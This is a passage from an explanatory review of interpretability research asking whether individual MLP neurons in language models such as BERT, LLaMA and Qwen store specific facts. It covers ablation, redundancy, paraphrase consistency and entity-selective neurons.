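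The recurrence is good evidence that these neurons don't each store one fact. The original procedure's paraphrase filter wouldn't have removed them, since a neuron that scores highly on every prompt also scores highly on every paraphrase. But in BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, so the problem seems to affect BERT less.

The rise in probability is harder to interpret. With the original formula, removing a neuron with a positive score lowers the answer's probability, so removing 20 of them should rarely raise it. The ranking may have used the absolute values of the scores, which would have put neurons that lower the answer's probability on the list. Or the neurons may interact strongly. Reporting the signed scores and the effect of zeroing each neuron separately would settle this.

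The choice of layer matters as well. *ACE* (2025) reports that the final layers of Qwen3-8B seem to serve more to produce output than to store knowledge, and Balogh accepts that MLPs in the middle layers may promote correct answers. If so, the last layer of a model that generates text is a poor place to look for facts. The other evidence for routing is weak. Copying the top neurons' activations from one country's prompt to another's never made the model give the first country's capital, but this was tried on only five pairs, and Balogh treats it as an illustration. The replication used 20 prompts, one layer and one small model whose architecture differs from BERT's, so it is a reason for caution about the method but does not refute the original results, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

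### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Another difficulty for the original claim is that a model may have more than one way to produce the same answer. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) describe cases where suppressing either of two sets of neurons hardly affects an answer, but suppressing both makes it much less likely. They call these neurons degenerate knowledge neurons. The earlier function min(n₁ + n₂, 1) shows the same pattern.

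In a larger study, *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) grouped a fact's neurons by the strength of the connections between them. In GPT-2, suppressing some of the groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.32 percent on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60 percent. Suppressing all the groups also removes more neurons, which would increase the effect even if the groups didn't back each other up. But the drop stayed small until the last group was gone, which fits the idea that any one group is nearly enough to produce the answer.

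The neurons found for a fact also depend on how the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured this with a consistency score. The score is the share of neurons found for a fact that appear for more than one wording. If three wordings yield the sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {d}, only a appears more than once, so the score is 1/4. In LLaMA3-8B, 77 percent of facts fell below the paper's threshold for consistency under all three attribution methods. With the original method, the average score was 0.03 for those facts and only 0.16 for the rest.

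Low consistency could simply mean that the attributions are unstable, so the interventions are stronger evidence. Suppressing or amplifying the neurons found for one wording affected the answer to that wording more than doing the same to the neurons found for its paraphrases. The same was true of erasing facts. For the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, zeroing the weights of one wording's neurons scored 0.34 on that wording but 0.04 on the others. Zeroing the weights of the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

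Chen and colleagues suggest that such neurons belong to a query rather than a fact, and that attention helps select them. They also propose a better way to choose neurons for editing, favouring those whose scores are high on average across wordings and vary little. With neurons chosen this way, erasing scored 0.30 on the other wordings and raised perplexity by only 9 percent. This refinement is useful for editing, but it also makes the original idea of a few fixed neurons per fact less plausible for this model.

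Whole layers can substitute for one another too. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". They passed the representation of the name through only a few chosen layers. The layers in between received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, so they couldn't supply anything about Merkel. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

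In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually deeper and longer, that produced the same answer. The experiment works with layers, so it can't rule out an important neuron inside one of them. But it shows why ablating a neuron in a normal run doesn't establish that the model has no other way to recall the fact.

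Hochman and colleagues use this to explain the older finding that the best places to edit a fact often differ from the places where localisation methods find it. An edit may work because it changes a necessary step in retrieval, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. The same explanation could apply to the edits in BERT.

### Neurons for entities

The best recent evidence for highly specific neurons concerns people and places, not single facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond strongly and steadily to one entity across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They ranked neurons by how consistently each one activated, without using integrated gradients. For 99 percent of 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers.

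They then multiplied the neuron's activation by a negative number. For the Obama neuron, a multiplier of −3 cut the measure of recall for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 showed a similarly selective effect. Misspellings, acronyms and other languages mostly led to the same neuron, so the neuron doesn't just detect one string of letters.

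Yona and colleagues call this evidence of necessity, but a negative multiplier reverses the neuron's signal instead of just removing it. That could disrupt recall even if the model could manage without the neuron. Setting the activation to zero or to its average would be a better test.

The opposite experiment is more impressive. In questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", the researchers gave X the average representation of many entities, then activated a single entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, a correct answer appeared among its top five next tokens 63.3 percent of the time. With no neuron activated, or with another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8 percent. Tuning the activation strength for each entity makes the result somewhat optimistic, but the gap is far too large for tuning to explain. The effects were weaker and less consistent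 in the other six models.

At least in this model, a single neuron can therefore be enough to make the model recall facts about a person. But the neuron may only identify the person, while later layers supply the spouse or birthplace, so the result doesn't mean that the neuron stores those facts. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points.

MLPs may hold facts even if individual neurons do not. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) regards the work on locating and editing facts as strong evidence that they do, and cites studies in which trained models store facts at close to the maximum efficiency theory allows. A layer's weights could jointly hold many facts without any one neuron holding a whole fact. To test storage in the Obama neuron, researchers could check whether the spouse's name is already recoverable from the residual stream right after that neuron's layer, or only after later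 MLPs have run. They could then change the neuron's output weights and see whether the answer about the spouse changes while the answer about the birthplace does not.
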